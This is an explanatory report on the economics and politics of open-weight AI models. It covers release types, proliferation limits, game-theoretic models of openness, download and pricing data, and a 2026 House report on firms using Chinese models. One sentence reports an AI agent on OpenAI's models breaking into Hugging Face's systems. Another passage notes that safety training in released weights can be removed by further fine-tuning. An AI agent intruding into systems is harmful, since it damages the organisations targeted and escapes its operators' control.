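# Who wants AI models to spread: the interests behind open release and the limits on it

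## Open-weight models and the limits proposed for them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking the developer. Companies and governments disagree about how freely developers should release such models. The dispute has drawn in groups with very different stakes because it involves trade with China, software prices, the risk of cyberattacks and who will control the technology.

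### Weights and the ways of releasing a model

A language model predicts text one fragment at a time. It turns the words it has received into lists of numbers, multiplies these through many layers of arithmetic by other numbers called weights, or parameters, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight a little to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. The program that does the multiplying is fairly short, and versions of it are public. Almost all of the money a developer spends on chips, electricity and salaries goes into producing the weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines weights as "the set of learned parameters that overlay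 the model architecture".

A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is the leading example. Customers send text to a server and receive text back, while the weights stay on the machines of the companies that run the model. Anthropic can therefore set the price, refuse a customer, monitor traffic for abuse, and change or withdraw the model.

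The Chinese company Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026, then made it open-weight in early November by putting the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at any one time. Anyone with enough hardware can now run it privately or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

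An open-source model meets a stricter test. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data the developer cannot share may stay private if the developer describes it in full. *Introducing Olmicro* presents a recent example from Ai2, an American non-profit research institute. With the five Olmicro models, released on 30 November 2026, Ai2 published the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 snapshots saved during training. The largest of the five has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the number in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

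Politicians, journalists and companies often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay, in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calls the usual practice "open distribution". *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, replaces the division between open and closed with eight components, including computing power, data, code and weights, each of which can be more or less open. The weights still matter most to the politics of release because access to them lets outsiders repurpose a model, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles them out for that reason.

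### What follows from publishing the weights

Copying a model costs almost nothing. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and every copy is identical. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open-weight models take a great deal of computing power and skill to run or retrain, so the danger of their misuse lies mainly with well-funded groups. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Small models can be run without that much computing power or skill. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone and needs no signal.

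A developer also cannot take back a release. Anthropic can correct a fault for every customer at once, whereas Moonshot can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Licence terms help little: Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. In 2026, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. No order could do the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody has a list of the machines that hold copies. To a regulator, this is a loss of control. To Landay, the Anthropic episode instead shows how quickly access to a closed model can become a bargaining chip in a trade dispute, with its users caught in the middle.

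Safeguards are easy to remove from a downloaded model. Some of a closed model's protection comes from filters that the developer runs on incoming requests and outgoing answers, and a person who runs the weights at home can leave them out. The rest is in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which a short round of further training can undo. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident, through small, harmless-looking changes, which standard evaluations often failed to flag. Better remedies still need research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its aims methods that make a model reliably "unlearn" a dangerous capability, and tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation.

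A developer can try to leave a dangerous skill out of a model from the start. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro so that the release would not go beyond what freely available models could already do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. Removing the material lowered the score by about a tenth, while the extra training since K3 had more than doubled it.

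Moonshot's reasoning rests on what researchers call marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro gave attackers little that was new. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases can add a great deal of harm even if no single release does.

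Analysts disagree about how much harm open models have done so far. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the centre-right American think tank American Action Forum, describes the evidence of added risk as limited and in some cases speculative. Özcan and colleagues accepted in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Criminals do use open models. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that its makers built on the open model GPT-J. Defenders use them too. When an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company asked a closed model to help analyse the attack. The request triggered the model's guardrails, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model from Z.AI instead.

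### Distillation

A closed model's answers reveal some of what it has learned, even though its weights stay secret. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another and usually stronger model, the teacher. In the textbook version, the student learns from the probability *p(w)* that the teacher gives each possible next fragment of text *w*. If the student gives *w* the probability *q(w)*, training reduces the sum over all fragments of *p(w)* log(*p(w)*/*q(w)*), which reaches zero only when the two models agree. Customers of a closed model seldom see those probabilities, but they can still ask the model a very large number of questions, store the answers, and train a student to reproduce them. The student never receives the teacher's weights, and it can differ from the teacher in size and design.

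Developers routinely distil their own large models to make small ones that are cheap to run. The technique becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor, since the student's developer saves much of the expense of working out good answers. Nobel and colleagues describe the models of DeepSeek and other Chinese labs as rivals to the proprietary Western systems "upon which they were built". It is hard to tell from outside how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation. A ban on publishing weights would still leave developers able to distil closed models. Open weights make distillation easier, because the student's developer can see all of the teacher's output probabilities and no company is monitoring the traffic.

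### Where the models stand in December 2026

Closed American models lead, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on 3 December by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows daily until the next release. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In 2024 it estimated 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Both measures count only publicly available models, and the closed labs may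 have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### The kinds of limit

A proliferation limit is any rule that restricts who may release, obtain, export or use capable models. The proposals in circulation are of these kinds:

- Testing before release would oblige a developer to show that a model is safe enough, by some agreed standard, before publishing its weights.
- Liability for developers would let people who suffer harm through a model sue the company that made it, possibly even after a stranger has altered it.
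- Bans on foreign models would stop companies at home from using models made in a rival country, for example by putting the developers on a trade blacklist.
- Procurement and disclosure rules would keep certain models out of public agencies, or make companies reveal which models they use and what tests they have run.
- Export controls on weights require a developer to get a government licence before a model's weights, or sometimes access to the model, may go abroad.
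- Export controls on chips deny a rival country the hardware for training strong models, and in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using chips that such rules forbid.

These rules apply at different points. Chip controls apply before training, while testing rules and export controls on weights can work only before publication. Bans and procurement rules apply to users, whom their own government can still regulate even when it can't control the weights. Liability depends on a court's power over the developer, which an American court may not have over a company in Beijing.

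A rule can also burden open models much more than closed ones without mentioning either. Nobel and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required monitoring and control after release that no developer of an open-weight model could provide. A defender of such rules would answer that open models are treated differently because their risks are different. Even Tse and colleagues, one of whose two organisations makes open-weight models, conclude that tests before an open release need more cautious triggers, because the developer of a closed model can still catch some problems after release.

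### "Diffusion" and "proliferation"

People who want more open release and people who want less often use different words for the same spread of AI models. "Diffusion" comes from economics, where it means the gradual take-up of an invention, and it usually describes the adoption of AI by firms, public services and countries as something welcome. "Proliferation" comes from arms control and describes something to prevent. A hospital and a criminal gang may download the same file, and a speaker's choice of word tends to show which of them the speaker has in mind. Tse and colleagues, for instance, list "diffusion of power" among the benefits of open weights.

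Word choice is not a reliable sign of which side a group is on. Özcan and colleagues use both words for the spread of open-weight models within a few pages. The Biden administration named a 2025 export rule the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", though the rule was meant to restrict the sale of chips and the transfer of weights. A group's requests to legislators are better evidence.

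### The question

Free weights make some groups richer or safer and leave others poorer or more exposed. One would expect the first to defend open release and the second to ask for limits, and some cases easily fit this pattern. Nvidia, which sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, was among the companies that signed a public letter against "premature restrictions" in July 2026. Other cases are harder to interpret. Z.AI makes open-weight models but signed a document calling for extra caution before releasing them. It may have done so out of conviction or to head off stricter rules written by others. Almost any position can look self-interested in hindsight, so to test fairly whether groups take the positions that their material interests predict, we have to state each prediction before looking at what the group has said, paid for or voted for.

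## Economic theory: who should gain from open release

A group may gain a great deal in total from open release and still never lobby for it, because no single member gains enough to bother. Predicting what a group will do therefore requires both an estimate of how much it stands to gain or lose and a reason to expect it to act. Economists and political scientists worked out most of this logic decades before language models existed.

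### Why small groups organise

A tariff on wheat raises the price every wheat farmer receives, including farmers who never paid dues to the lobby that won it. One farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, so a self-interested farmer keeps the money. If all farmers reason this way, nobody lobbies. The economist Mancur Olson generalized this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that rational members of a large group will not act for their common interest without coercion or some separate reward, even if they all agree on the goal.

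Whether one member of a group will pay for lobbying alone depends on the group's size. If lobbying costs *C* and wins a benefit *V* that *n* members share equally, one member will pay the full cost only when *V/n* is greater than *C*. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and wins $10 million. If two firms share the benefit, each gets $5 million, so either would pay for the campaign alone. If a million consumers share it, each gets $10, so none would.

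Large groups can organise if they find what Olson called selective incentives, which reward individuals who contribute or penalise those who do not. Many trade unions, for example, have made membership a condition of employment. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson noted that the unemployed have no such device and that no major country has an organisation to which most consumers belong. Voting only partly makes up for this. The legal scholar Coglianese observes that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, so politicians can often harm them without political consequences.

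A large group may still get a lobby by accident. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action*, a review essay published fifty years after the book, discusses a firm that sells a private good and spends some of the profit on a public one. People who like cheap AI may get a lobby this way, paid for by a company that sells chips. Olson also argued that small groups have an advantage only on narrow questions, such as a tax loophole. On questions that divide a whole country, an industry faces other large organisations and often loses.

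### A ban on open release in Wilson's grid

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether a few people or many bear the costs, and whether a few or many enjoy the benefits, to explain what kind of politics each policy produces. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes the scheme in detail, and *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) lists Wilson's names for the four categories.

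Client politics arises when a policy benefits a few people and slightly burdens many. For example, an industry wins rules that keep competitors out and tries to avoid attention. Entrepreneurial politics arises when a policy burdens a few and benefits many, so somebody has to rouse the public against an evil. American car-safety laws of the 1960s passed this way despite objections from well-organised businesses. Interest-group politics sets one small group against another and ends in a bargain that both keep trying to reopen. In majoritarian politics, a policy burdens and benefits nearly everyone, and there may be no fight.

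A ban on publishing the weights of capable models fits every cell, depending on which of its effects one counts:

| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: closed-model labs against hosts and open-weight developers | Entrepreneurial politics: public safety against open-weight developers |
| **Many pay** | Client politics: closed-model labs against everyone who buys AI | Majoritarian politics: public safety against cheap AI |

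A ban on open release would benefit closed-model labs by removing their cheapest competitors. These labs are few, and each has a great deal at stake, so Olson's theory predicts that they will organise. Open-weight developers would lose, as would hosts, the companies that run open models on their own machines and sell access. Start-ups that build on those models would lose too, but they are numerous and each has less to spend on lobbying. The remaining effects would be spread across the population, who might face fewer cyberattacks but would pay slightly more for many products.

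Safety arguments do not show which of Wilson's cells applies. Wilson expected an industry protected from competition to defend that protection as a safety measure, and a public safety campaigner would use the same words. A closed-model lab may also sincerely believe that open release is dangerous while profiting from a ban. Whether a lab supports equally strict rules for its own models is more informative than its stated reasons.

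The grid has known weaknesses. DeLong reports that the legal scholar Peter Schuck asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. This applies to open release, since analysts disagree about how much harm it has added. Gustavsson objects that Wilson did not fix the starting point from which to count gains and losses. A firm that already relies on a downloaded model would see a ban as a loss, while a firm that was only thinking of using one might never notice. Wilson himself thought that organised groups can rarely get a wholly new policy adopted without a change in public opinion, often after a dramatic event.

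### Complements

Publishing a model's weights gives away something expensive to make. Spolsky (2002), in *Strategy Letter V*, explained why for-profit companies gave away software. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a company wants its product's complements to cost as little as possible. The lowest price that can last is the commodity price, which arises when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods. A company can push a complement towards that price by publishing its design or by paying programmers to write a free version. Netscape gave away its web browser because it hoped to make money on web server software.

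Suppose customers need both a model and time on a chip to run it, and they buy 100 − *P* units when the two together cost *P*. Suppose also that the chip seller has no costs. If the model costs 40, the seller earns most by charging 30, which sells 30 units and brings in 900. If the model is free, the best price is 50, which sells 50 units and brings in 2,500. The seller gains both from extra sales and from money that used to go to the model's developer.

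By this reasoning, cloud hosts, chip makers and consultants who install AI systems should all want free weights. But a company must keep something scarce to sell, and Spolsky mocked the computer maker Sun for trying to turn both software and hardware into commodities at once. Chip makers also have mixed interests, because closed-model labs buy enormous numbers of chips, partly with fees they would lose to free models.

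Companies can also use this strategy defensively. In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern argues that technology companies often give away products in fields far from their own to stop another company from controlling a layer they depend on. An application firm might support open models even if it never runs one, because their existence limits what a closed-model lab can charge.

### A worked price example

Companies sell access to language models by the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. RAND (2026) estimated that Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, cost one-sixth to one-fourth as much as their American rivals. If an application firm uses 10 billion tokens a month and a leading closed model costs $6 per million tokens, the firm would pay $60,000 a month. A hosted open model at one-sixth to one-fourth of that price would cost $10,000 to $15,000, saving the firm $45,000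 to $50,000 a month.

The firm keeps that money only if its competitors cannot do the same. If they can, competition lowers the application's price until most of the saving reaches customers. The host keeps little, because any other host can download the same weights and undercut it. Much of the $15,000 goes on chips and electricity.

A ban that removed the open model would move the money as follows, in dollars a month:

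| | Open model available | Ban, closed price unchanged | Ban, closed price up by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays | 15,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Closed-model lab receives | 0 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Host receives | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last column accounts for the loss of a competitor that had held down the closed model's price. If the ban covered only future releases, hosts could keep running the weights they already had, and the firm would lose its saving gradually as those models fell behind.

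Lower quality can wipe out the saving from an open model. Suppose the open model fails on two more requests in every hundred than the closed one, and an employee must repair each failure at a cost of $20. The extra failures cost $40,000 a month, which nearly cancels a saving of $45,000. Firms with easy, repetitive tasks therefore have the most to gain from open models. Ordinary chatbot users may not see the price difference. RAND found that price did not meaningfully explain which models people around the world use, since most rely on free versions.

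### When a developer chooses to open its model

The discussion so far has taken the developer's choice as given, but two formal models treat openness as something a developer chooses for profit. The rest of this section calls these models games to avoid confusion with AI models.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, have two players. A developer owns a general-purpose model of quality *a*, and a specialist can improve it to quality *b* for some particular use. A regulator first announces a threshold *t* for what counts as open and a penalty *p* for models that fall short. This resembles the EU AI Act, which spares open-source models some paperwork. The players then bargain over the share *s* of revenue that goes to the developer. Next the developer picks an openness *x* between 0 (withheld) and 1 (fully open), and last the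 specialist decides how much to improve the model. Revenue equals the final quality *b*, and the payoffs are:

- Developer: [*rx* + *s*(1 − *x*)]*b* − *ax* − *cb*(1 − *x*), minus *p* if *x* is below *t*
- Specialist: [1 − *s*(1 − *x*)]*b* − (*b* − *a*)²/*x* − *cbx*

Here *r* measures the reputation a developer earns from openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model. A developer that opens its model gives up its share of revenue and pays *ax* to document and release it. In return, it gains reputation and passes the running costs to the specialist, who can improve an open model much more cheaply.

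Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards and find that the specialist's best improvement, *b* − *a*, is *x*[1 − *s*(1 − *x*) − *cx*]/2. It never exceeds one half, however good the original model is. An improvement of one half would raise a weak model's quality sixfold, from *a* = 0.1 to *b* = 0.6, but a strong model's by only a tenth, from *a* = 5 to *b* = 5.5. The developer's income from a closed model also grows with *a*. Strong models therefore stay closed, while developers of weak ones often open them partway to attract specialists.

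The regulator's rule can have three results. If the penalty is below *t*(*s* + *a/b* − *r* − *c*)*b*, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both the developer and the specialist worse off. With a weak model, a well-chosen rule can leave both better off, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. With a stronger model, a rule that gets the model opened moves income from the developer to the specialist. The penalty needed to open a model rises roughly in line with its quality, so a penalty just large enough to open a weak model will not open a leading one.

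Qiu and colleagues leave out safety and competition between developers, and they represent every kind of openness with one number. They study pressure towards openness, whereas proliferation limits are pressure against it. Still, their result suggests that a limit on release would not hurt the owner of a leading model, who would have kept it closed anyway, but would hurt developers further back. Their game has no rival developer, so it cannot explain why the leader would want the limit.

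Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add a competing developer to the analysis. In the first of two periods, an established developer (the incumbent) chooses a high or low fee (*w*) and how open to make its model (*x*). A deployer, a firm that builds an application on the model, decides how much effort (*q*) to put into adapting it, and users respond to the application's quality. In the second period, an entrant offers another model at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

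Openness, *x*, lowers the cost of adapting the incumbent's model to *cq*²/(1 + *x*), where *q* is first-period effort. But published tools and designs also make the entrant's model cheaper to adapt later, by the same factor 1 + *x*. Against this, the deployer learns from using the incumbent's model, which divides the later cost of staying by 1 + *kq*, where *k* is the strength of the learning. When the fees match in the second period, the deployer stays if *kq* is at least *x*. The incumbent then has three strategies worth comparing. Under what Xu and colleagues call Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the deployer leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but limits openness enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model more, learns more and stays despite greater openness.

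Xu and colleagues illustrate the game with a revenue of 5 per unit of use, *c* = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas then give these profits for the incumbent over both periods:

| Learning *k* | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

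Openness first collapses and then recovers as learning gets stronger. Under a law requiring full openness, an incumbent that had chosen Dominate could no longer keep the deployer, so it would switch to Harvest and raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if it lowers total welfare, meaning all the firms' profits plus the users' gains. With these numbers, the trap covers a narrow range of *k*. At *k* = 0.25 the law raises welfare from 145.4 to 154.2, while at *k* = 0.26 it lowers welfare from 158.7 to 154.2. The analysis does not extend beyond a *k* of about 0.267.

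The same formulas give a rough idea of what a limit on rivals would be worth. If a law kept the entrant's model off the market at *k* = 0.10, the incumbent would charge the deployer the high fee in both periods, and the incumbent's profit would rise from 7.8 to 18.1. The deployer's second-period profit would fall from 31.6 to 5.1.

Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. One is that the two models are equally capable, which favours the entrant if it is an open-weight developer some months behind. Another is that the deployer's experience does not carry over to another model, and Xu and colleagues show that the trap can disappear when it does. Two more are that the entrant's fee never changes and that nobody suffers from misuse. The broader lesson that openness depends on competitive position is less sensitive to these assumptions, and Xu and colleagues point to companies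 whose choices have shifted. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark in 2026.

### Workers

Cheaper AI can raise or lower the demand for a worker's time. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write, and AI takes over six of them, leaving four hours of human work. Total hours rise if the lower price leads customers to order more than two and a half times as many reports, and fall if orders grow by less than that. Pay depends on the skill needed for the remaining four hours. Wages can rise if the work takes judgement that few people have, but they tend to fall if almost anyone can check the machine's draft, because more people compete for the work. If AI takes over all ten hours, extra orders create no work for people.

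Open weights affect this mainly through price, and the effect is usually small. In the example above, a customer request cost 60 cents with the closed model and 15 cents with the open one. A difference of 45 cents will seldom change an employer's decision about whether to replace an hour of labour. Price matters more for long tasks that use many millions of tokens, and in places where wages are very low. Workers therefore have much more at stake in how employers use AI and who receives the savings than in whether the weights are public. They can also organise to influence these decisions, because unions have the selective incentives that consumers lack.

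### Nations

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes governments' frequent assumption that the country that invents a technology gains the most from it. According to Wellisz's (2024) review of the book in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding argues that long-run growth comes more from adopting general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across many sectors than from dominating a few leading industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* gives Ding's example of Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s. Japan did not overtake the United States because American employers had more software engineers and used them to spread computers more widely through the workforce.

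On this view, a country without a leading lab can still do well from AI, and free weights help because its firms can adapt a model to their own language or industry without depending on a foreign company. By the same argument, the leading country's firms would benefit from cheap models wherever they came from. But Ding stresses skills, and publishing weights does not train engineers. Ding's evidence also concerns growth over decades, while a government worried about cyberattacks next year may care more about who has the strongest model now.

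A follower country's developers also give up little by publishing their models, because customers will not pay much for a closed model that is worse than the leader's. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), China's labs benefit in return because wide use leads outsiders to improve the models, and the improvements attract more users. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* attributes the spread of Chinese models to their low price and the freedom to customise them. A country that caught up would have more to lose by publishing, because its companies could charge for closed models and its government would have capabilities worth keeping from rivals. This argument applies the result of Qiu and colleagues to countries.

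### Five predictions

These predictions concern what groups ask for and spend money on.

1. Sellers of complements and heavy users of AI will back open release. Hosts should be the firmest supporters. Chip makers that depend on a few closed-model labs for most of their sales should be more cautious.
2. Closed-model labs will back limits, especially limits that bind open models more tightly than their own. A lab that opposed such limits, or asked for rules that cost it as much as its open rivals, would count against the prediction.
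3. Diffuse groups will stay quiet. Consumers and potential victims of misuse should rarely appear in a dispute unless a company, union or campaigner takes up their cause, or a disaster makes the question a national one.
4. Countries behind the leaders will favour openness and cool on it as they catch up. The clearest test would be a government that starts to restrict its own labs' releases once their models match the best.
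5. Workers will care about how AI is used, not whether weights are public. Their organisations should bargain over layoffs, monitoring and pay, and should seldom take a position on open release.

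## Usage and price data: who gains and who bears the costs

In theory, hosts, chip sellers and application firms all have a stake in open models. Whether they do in practice depends on how much people use the models and how much money they save by doing so. Sales figures can't settle this because they leave out free downloads. Researchers have instead used download counts and prices on a marketplace for hosted models. In 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives also questioned companies directly.

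### Whose models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked for the site, and the team used its internal logs, which are more precise than the public counters. Raw counts are misleading because a lot of software downloads models automatically. One popular program for running models, for example, downloads an old, tiny language model during routine testing. The team therefore counted each user at most once a day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To compare countries, it also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's release, since by then automatic downloads far outnumber those by real users.

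The table gives percentages of the downloads that remained.

| Downloads credited to | All models since June 2020 | Models released in the year to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7 | 33.8 |
| International or online groups | 11.3 | 23.8 |
| China | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| United States | 27.5 | 15.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together made up 40% to 60% of downloads. Hobbyists then began adapting open image models in large numbers, and the three companies' share shrank. China overtook the United States in downloads in the last year of the data, mostly because of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, which together accounted for about 14%. Longpre and colleagues also tracked concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Ten developers with a tenth of the market each would score 0.1, and a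 monopolist would score 1. The index fell steeply until 2024 and began to rise in 2025.

The national shares depend on who gets credit for a copy. The account with the most downloads in the last year, at 16.4%, belongs to a community that compresses other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. If it posts a smaller version of a Qwen model, the downloads are counted under the community, not Alibaba. Crediting the original developers would probably raise both the Chinese and the American shares, but the table doesn't include the data needed to calculate by how much.

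Most people who download models choose small ones. The average size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A model of the median size runs easily on a laptop. A few well-equipped users account for the rise in the average, and only they can run anything close to the leading models.

The Chinese share has probably grown a good deal since then. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the House committees' figure of 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. Different counting methods could explain part of the jump from Longpre and colleagues' 17%. Growth also fits a congressional advisory body's finding, reported in The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, that Chinese models now lead the usage rankings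 on both Hugging Face and OpenRouter.

### The savings that firms pass up

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes each customer's request to a company that runs the model the customer has chosen. Nagle and Yue (*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, 2025) used its data to compare open and closed models. They collected daily prices and token counts from May to September 2025 and matched the models to their scores on public tests of science questions, programming and conversation.

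Closed models took about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens that summer, against $0.23 for open models. Open models were much closer in quality, scoring about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, the best open models took an average of 13 weeks to match a new leading closed model, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

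To see whether price and quality could explain the closed models' lead, Nagle and Yue fitted the equation log(tokens) = *a* × log(price) + *b* × (test scores) + *c* × (open or closed) to between 82 and 264 models. Their estimates of *c* ran from −1.0 to −2.1, which means an open model got at most about 37% (*e*^−1.0) of the use of a closed model with the same price and scores. When they let the effect of openness vary with test scores, the estimate stayed negative but was too imprecise to rule out zero.

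Some popular closed models performed worse and cost more than an open rival. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test, by 75% to 67%, and on a programming test. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. For each week from June to August, Nagle and Yue looked for pairs like this and calculated the savings from switching by multiplying the closed model's tokens by the price difference. Customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of their total spending, with a middle estimate of 70.6%. Applying that rate to a 2025 market of $35.1 billion gives the paper's headline figure of $24.8 billion a year in savings that users forgo.

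OpenRouter's data are weak evidence about the whole market, because the marketplace handles just under 1% of it. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter to measure usage but rejected it because its range of models and customers is limited. Nagle and Yue argue that this bias makes their estimate conservative, since people who join a marketplace should be more willing than most to try a cheap alternative. That argument holds for firms that buy all their AI as a service, but firms that run open models on their own machines have already made the saving and don't appear in the data. Two other ways of sizing the market raise the estimate to as high as $48.3 billion. Nagle also has a professional interest in the result. He is advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, and in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) he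 presented the result to its members as value they could help to realize.

An open model that scores better on tests may not be better for the customer. Nagle and Yue list reasons why a firm might stay with a closed model, but say they cannot tell which ones explain firms' choices. Tests may miss reliability or tone. The firm may have spent months tuning its instructions to one model, or want a large supplier that will accept legal responsibility. It may also not have noticed the alternatives, or wrongly believe that a Chinese model sends data to China even when it runs on an American server. A firm that pays more for reliability is getting something for its money, but one that misunderstands where its data would go is wasting money, and a limit on open release would take away a saving it does not know it could make.

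*The Price of Progress* (2025) compares models by the cost of running a whole test, which accounts for some models using more tokens to reach an answer. Open models gave the best value at low and moderate cost, while closed models made the fewest errors. A firm whose tasks are near the limit of what models can do therefore has a reason to pay more for a closed model.

Nagle and Yue also estimated what open-model users would pay if open models disappeared and each user moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would rise by 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This smaller figure may be the more useful one for a debate about limits. The increase is small partly because few customers used open models and partly because the closed labs sell cheap models too. But the calculation assumes closed prices would stay the same. If open rivals hold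 those prices down, as Nagle and Yue suspect but cannot prove, a ban would cost more. It would also cost more in late 2026, now that more firms use open models.

Some users want open models for reasons that prices don't reflect. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) read 134 discussions posted between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members valued privacy, the freedom to experiment, and a model that no company could change or withdraw overnight. They complained that the tools were hard to learn and that closed systems performed better. People like these are strongly attached to open release, but a forum of enthusiasts is weak evidence about ordinary users.

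### What three American companies told Congress

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November 2026, after seven months of document requests and briefings. The committees studied the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another writes summaries of roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had used 25 families of Chinese models. It counted only families that had cost at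 least $5,000 to run, so the 25 together may have cost as little as $125,000. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model it sells under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot AI.

The companies' reasons were mostly about cost. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* includes an April letter in which the chairmen quote Airbnb's public explanation that Qwen was "fast and cheap". The committees accept that Chinese open-weight models are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems, and they found no American open-weight model that matched them on both price and performance.

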